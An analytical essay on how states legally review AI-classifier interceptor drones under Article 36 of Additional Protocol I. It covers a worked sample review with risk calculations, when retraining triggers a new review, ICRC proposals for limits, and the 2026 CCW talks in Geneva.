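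The second question matters most for an interceptor. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, and very few interceptors meet that definition. An interceptor whose classifier works well over the sea but badly over a city would still pass, so the useful part of the review is the list of restrictions on its use.

American reviews also have a narrower scope than Article 36, covering weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare in general. A 1979 Army regulation narrowed the scope further by counting a component as part of a weapon system only if it has a direct injuring or damaging effect. Read literally, this would exclude a classifier, which injures nobody by itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons largely fixes this by requiring a legal review of the whole autonomous system, but it might not cover a recognition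 module that an army buys separately to help its crews. The Netherlands and Switzerland avoid the problem by requiring reviewers to consider a targeting sensor that an army buys as part of a missile system.

### A sample review

Suppose a state party to the Protocol wants to buy interceptor drones to defend a power station near a town. An operator activates up to six of them at a time. They patrol and ram any aircraft that a learned classifier labels as a Shahed-type drone, unless the operator calls them off. The maker froze the classifier before delivery, and a separate component enforces three hard constraints:

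1. **Place:** the interceptors may strike only inside a mapped zone over farmland, at heights between 300 and 3,000 metres.
2. **Time:** they may strike only in the 20 minutes after activation, and only while the authorities have closed the airspace.
3. **Reply:** they may not strike an aircraft that has given a valid IFF reply or any civil transponder signal.

The reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies. It does, because the weapon is new to this state. No treaty specifically prohibits interceptor drones, so the reviewer turns to the general rules, chiefly distinction, proportionality and precautions. Applying them requires a good deal of evidence from engineers and air traffic controllers.

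| Question | Evidence the reviewer needs | What would cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| What else flies there? | Traffic records for the zone, with the airspace open and closed | Plans to use the weapon in other places |
| What does the classifier mistake for a Shahed? | Tests on aircraft, civil drones and birds left out of training, in every season | No examples of a type that flies locally |
| Does the place rule hold? | Flights with satellite navigation jammed | A single source of position |
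| Does the time rule hold? | Trials with the radio link cut, and a record of who announces closures | Closures that reach the battery but not local pilots |
| Whom does the reply rule miss? | The share of local aircraft without a working transponder | Old microlights with no transponder |
| Where does the wreckage fall? | Fall calculations for the whole zone and a map of houses | Farm workers in the fields at harvest time |
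| Can the operator step in? | Timed trials with ordinary crews and frequent false alarms | Crews who approve everything |

A simple calculation shows why the reviewer needs the first row as much as the second. Suppose the operator activates the system 200 times a year. With the airspace closed, a light aircraft strays into the zone in one activation out of 20, so ten do so in a year. If one in five has no working transponder, and the classifier mistakes one in 100 for a Shahed, the expected number of attacks on light aircraft is

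10 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one in fifty years

With the airspace open and three light aircraft in the zone during each activation, it is

600 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 1.2 a year

The weapon and its classifier are identical in both cases. The figures also depend on the classifier being equally accurate for aircraft with and without transponders. If the aircraft without transponders are mostly microlights, and the classifier misclassifies one in ten microlights as a Shahed, both figures become ten times larger.

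No legal rule determines whether one mistaken attack in fifty years is acceptable, but more than one a year in normal use would be very hard to defend. A sensible reviewer would therefore approve the weapon only with the closure rule in place, and would want to know who can switch that rule off.

Buchan gives several reasons why AI makes this review difficult. Developers often can't explain what a neural network does, its training data may be too limited, a system that keeps learning may change its behaviour, and enemies may tamper with the software or disguise objects. Where technical experts can't resolve these doubts, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defensive purposes or predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If these restrictions aren't enough, the state cannot lawfully field the weapon.

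Restricting interceptors to predictable surroundings is much more useful than restricting them to defensive purposes. The defensive restriction adds little, because the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was defending itself.

Buchan also warns that without a technical explanation, a classifier's good test results may be "more luck than judgement". This seems too strong for conditions that the tests covered well. If a frozen classifier has correctly spared 3,000 crewed aircraft in summer over farmland, luck is unlikely to be the reason, even though nobody can say which features the classifier relies on. An explanation matters more when the army wants to use the classifier in snow or over a harbour, where the tests provide little evidence. Hard constraints help the reviewer by keeping the weapon within tested conditions.

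### Review as advice to commanders

Some legal questions cannot be answered when the state buys the weapon. For example, whether the expected harm from wreckage is excessive depends on who is in the fields below at the time and what the Shahed is about to hit. Buchan's main proposal is for reviewers to help with such questions by attaching conditions and guidance to their approval. Review then becomes a "dyadic process", in which the reviewer both checks the weapon and informs the commander who will use it. Australia's guide to legal reviews already allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful, subject to listed "employment considerations".

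Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. The vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately when moving fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these test results into a checklist, so that commanders send the vehicle out only when it can operate lawfully.

The reviewer of the hypothetical interceptor could write a similar list, covering snow, a replacement camera or a crop-spraying season. A tired crew may skip an item on a checklist, so an automated monitor should enforce every item a machine can measure. The list should be reserved for things only people can know, such as whether the local flying club has received the closure notice.

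The proposal can protect people only if the guidance reaches the crew, but governments often classify their reviews. Battlefield commanders may legally conduct a review themselves, but Buchan doubts that they and their legal advisers would have enough technical and legal expertise to review complex AI. An officer who buys a recognition module with unit funds and installs it on an interceptor would be in this position.

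### When an update needs a new review

A review covers the weapon that the reviewer examined. If developers freeze a classifier before use, that weapon stays the same until they retrain or replace the model.

States and scholars disagree about which changes make an old weapon "new". Buchan argues that a material change requires a new review, but rejects continuous review throughout a weapon's life. Under this test, making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient doesn't require a review, but changing software that defends a state's own networks so that it can attack others' networks does. Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote in 2016 that any change in use or capability leads to further review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons from conception through their years in service.

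The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, takes a position between these. According to its position paper on autonomous weapons, a state must review a weapon again if a software change, such as one from machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or engages targets.

Taken literally, the ICRC's rule would require a review after nearly every retraining, since retraining can alter the classifier's answer for any object. Buchan's test leaves someone to decide whether the alteration is material, which nobody can know without testing the new model. For the imaginary interceptor, the rules might work out as follows:

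| Change | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| A lighter battery | No |
| A new map of the zone, over similar farmland | Probably not, but a legal adviser should check it |
| The same target type, retrained on newer pictures | Yes for the ICRC if selection changes; for Buchan only if the change is material |
| Commercial quadcopters added to the target profile | Yes |
| Use over a city with the airspace open | Yes, because the expected use has changed |
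| The state joins a treaty on autonomous weapons | Yes, according to Buchan, because the law that binds it has changed |

A practical compromise for the third row is to agree in advance on the test that a retrained model must pass. The first review would fix a set of test recordings, a maximum number of mistakes for each kind of aircraft, and the constraints that no update may change. A retrained model that stayed within these limits would need only a short confirmation, while one that exceeded them would get a full review. American regulators of medical devices already approve some updates to learned software under plans agreed beforehand. The method works only if the developers never train on the test recordings.

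A system that keeps learning while in use is harder to review, because the model that carries out an attack does not yet exist when the reviewer approves the system. The ICRC considers that a weapon whose functioning can change after activation is likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because its user cannot foresee its effects. Australia's continuing review would catch slow changes between missions, but not a change during a 20-minute patrol.

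Engineers can allow some of this learning safely by separating it from the decision to fire. Interceptors could record sensor data during a patrol, and developers could then retrain the model and test it before the next release. If the model changed in flight, the rules on place and time would still hold because they don't depend on the model. But the interceptor could start attacking a new kind of aircraft inside the zone, and no reviewer would have assessed that behaviour.

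### A four-step argument for learned selection

A government that wants to field the imaginary interceptor might defend it like this:

1. A commander may activate an interceptor only if every strike that could foreseeably follow would be lawful.
2. Hard constraints limit which strikes can follow.
3. Within those limits, everything that matches the target profile is a military objective.
4. Letting a learned classifier select targets within those limits is therefore lawful.

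The ICRC would accept the first step. It reasons that the attack begins at activation, because nobody makes a legal judgement after that, much as the law on mines applies from the time soldiers lay them. On this view, the commander must consider "any and all possible strikes" in the whole area for as long as the weapon is active. Other lawyers date the attack from the moment the weapon selects a target, or treat a whole patrol as one attack. The ICRC's view is the most demanding for an interceptor, because a commander who activates it at nine o'clock must consider an ambulance helicopter that might take off at ten past.

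If "every strike" meant every physically possible one, no weapon would pass, since an artillery shell can always go astray. IHL requires feasible precautions and reasonable judgement, and the ICRC itself asks users to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". A better first step would be that the commander must reasonably expect every strike to be lawful. One mistake in fifty years may be compatible with that expectation, but more than one a year is not.

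The second step holds for rules about place and time if the monitor enforcing them has good data. It is weaker for the reply rule, which does not protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed. The constraints limit where the interceptor strikes, but wreckage may still land outside the zone.

The third step combines two claims. The first is that the classifier correctly recognises the profile, which is for the testers to determine. The second is that an object that truly fits the profile is always a lawful target, and whether that is true depends on the kind of object.

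Under IHL, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy cruise missile or Shahed in flight meets both conditions wherever it is, because it has no civilian use. Correctly identifying either one also settles its legal status, so the third step is strong for them.

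A commercial quadcopter becomes a military objective only through its use. The enemy may shoot one down if a soldier is flying it to direct artillery, but the same model is a civilian object when a rescue team flies it to look for people under rubble. Even a classifier that never mistook anything else for this model could not tell these flights apart. The ICRC makes the same point about vehicles, noting that a merchant ship is unlikely to match a submarine's signature, whereas soldiers and fleeing civilians both drive utility trucks.

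Hard constraints can partly repair the third step of the argument by keeping the weapon in a closed strip along the front, where almost every quadcopter belongs to an army and a commander can reasonably assume that any given one is military. In a town well behind the lines, where few quadcopters are military, the presumption of civilian status would forbid the attack. Unlike the argument for missiles, which depends on what the object is, the argument for quadcopters depends on who happens to be flying in the area that week.

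Another fix is to narrow the profile to quadcopters that carry a munition. Such a drone is a weapon, wherever its owner bought it, so it arguably counts as a military objective by nature. But this makes recognition harder, because the classifier has to distinguish a small bomb from a parcel of medicine carried by the same kind of drone.

The fourth step doesn't follow even if the first three are true, because the third concerns only distinction. A strike on a real Shahed is still unlawful if the commander should expect its wreckage to cause excessive harm to civilians. The commander must also take precautions. In the ICRC's view, a weapon's speed doesn't excuse a lack of precautions if another available weapon would have given a person time to check.

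Under international humanitarian law (IHL), a state may let a frozen, well-tested classifier pick out missiles and purpose-built attack drones for a short time in closed airspace, if the commander has judged that wreckage anywhere in the zone would not cause excessive harm and that no safer method is feasible. Many of those who think IHL requires people to make the legal judgements should accept this, because people make them when they activate the system. This reasoning does not support a patrol that attacks any small drone over a town.

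### The limits the ICRC wants

The ICRC has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its position paper, published in October 2025 and updated that December, proposes a new treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would set limits on all other autonomous weapons.

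| Proposed rule | The imaginary interceptor |
|---|---|
| Users can understand, predict and explain the effects | Depends on the tests, and on what "explain" means |
| No targeting of people | Complies |
| Only military objectives by nature | Complies while the profile covers only Shahed-type drones |
| Limited area and duration | Complies |
| Limited number of engagements | Complies, with six drones that each ram one target |
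| No civilians or civilian objects present | Doubtful, since farmland is rarely empty |
| A person can supervise, intervene and deactivate where feasible; otherwise the weapon must self-destruct or become harmless | Complies if each drone becomes harmless when it loses its link |

The ICRC draws these limits partly from older treaties. In 1907, states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once the side that laid them lost control of them. In 1997, they banned landmines that a person sets off but not those meant for vehicles. The proposed ban on targeting people follows the 1997 ban. But it would not protect the pilot of a fighter jet, because the ICRC counts fighter jets as military by nature.

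The limit on situations would cause the most trouble for air defence. The ICRC's list makes no exception for a battery that protects a city, even though the battery is there because civilians are present. A government could fairly object that the rule would expose people to missiles in order to protect them from interceptors. The rule would apply only to autonomous weapons, so the city could still use a battery whose operator picks each target. The delay while the operator chooses would matter little against a propeller-driven Shahed but could be fatal against a ballistic missile.

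The ban on unpredictable weapons is also unclear. In one passage, the position paper objects to machine learning that changes a weapon's functioning after activation, which would allow frozen classifiers. In another, it gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as an example of those likely to have unpredictable effects, which could cover almost every new interceptor. The first reading makes more sense, since a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same image, and testers can measure how often its answers are wrong. But they still can't explain those answers, so a strict reading of "explain" would ban even a classifier with an excellent record.

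### Is existing law enough?

Several governments say no new limits are needed. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia's delegate said that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions. Russia accepts that people must control such weapons but wants each state to decide how. Türkiye said in another United Nations transcript that phrases about control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

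Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of armed conflict, similarly argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the existing rules on weapons and attacks can deal with unlawful uses. Buchan does not take a side on a new treaty, but Buchan's account of Article 36 gives this view some support, since a reviewer can already restrict a weapon or find it unlawful. Buchan also rejects the view that reviewers must separately test weapons against "the dictates of public conscience", a phrase from a long-standing clause in the laws of war. That clause would matter more for weapons that target people than for interceptors.

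The ICRC partly agrees with its critics, saying that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But it notes that states disagree about what existing law requires, and says a treaty would settle this. Under existing law, a reviewer in one country could approve an interceptor that attacks every quadcopter over a town, while a reviewer in another could cite the same articles to refuse it.

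The case for existing law also depends on states conducting reviews, and the estimate that fewer than 20 do so seriously weakens it. A treaty would not make a negligent government careful, but a rule such as "only military objectives by nature" is much easier to apply than a general duty of distinction. A manufacturer or a foreign buyer could also check a target profile against that rule without seeing a secret review.

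### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have debated such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In 2023, the convention's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, known as the GGE on LAWS, already called for limits on target types, duration and area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

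The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. It would also have barred weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters. If states had adopted that wording, it would have supported most of the imaginary interceptor's constraints and ruled out a patrol that extended its own zone.

The ICRC (2026) welcomed two provisions of a later draft, from July. One prohibited using these weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires, and the other required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC also wanted the draft to limit targets to military objectives by nature. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form.

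The text became weaker in places. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the last session, records the changes that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made on 3 September. He removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. He changed another, which had asked states to ensure an understanding of the weapon, to require only that the weapon "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure.

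The states reached consensus on the night of 4 September, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). In den Bosch presented the result to the preparatory meeting the following week. In his summary, three of the agreed elements bear on an interceptor's limits:

- The text affirms that IHL applies and sets out related prohibitions and regulations.
- It requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them.
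- It lists measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood".

The summary does not mention a restriction to military objectives by nature, and it does not make clear how much of the earlier wording on targets, area and duration was kept. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

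The requirement about effects is the most useful of the three for a legal reviewer. It covers different circumstances, so a single accuracy figure from the front would not meet it. It is also less strict than the ICRC's wording, since a state could use a frozen classifier's test results to show that people can understand its effects, without explaining how the network works.

The text is not a treaty, and the convention's Review Conference was left to decide the next step in November. Austria and six other states led a push for negotiations on a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Jurist reported that the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia blocked those negotiations. On 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument.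 States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which was limited to elements of a possible instrument, but the states that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028.

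A state that buys an interceptor with a learned classifier today will probably have no treaty rule written specifically for such weapons. Its legal reviewer can still make approval conditional on limits on targets, area and duration, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I allows that.
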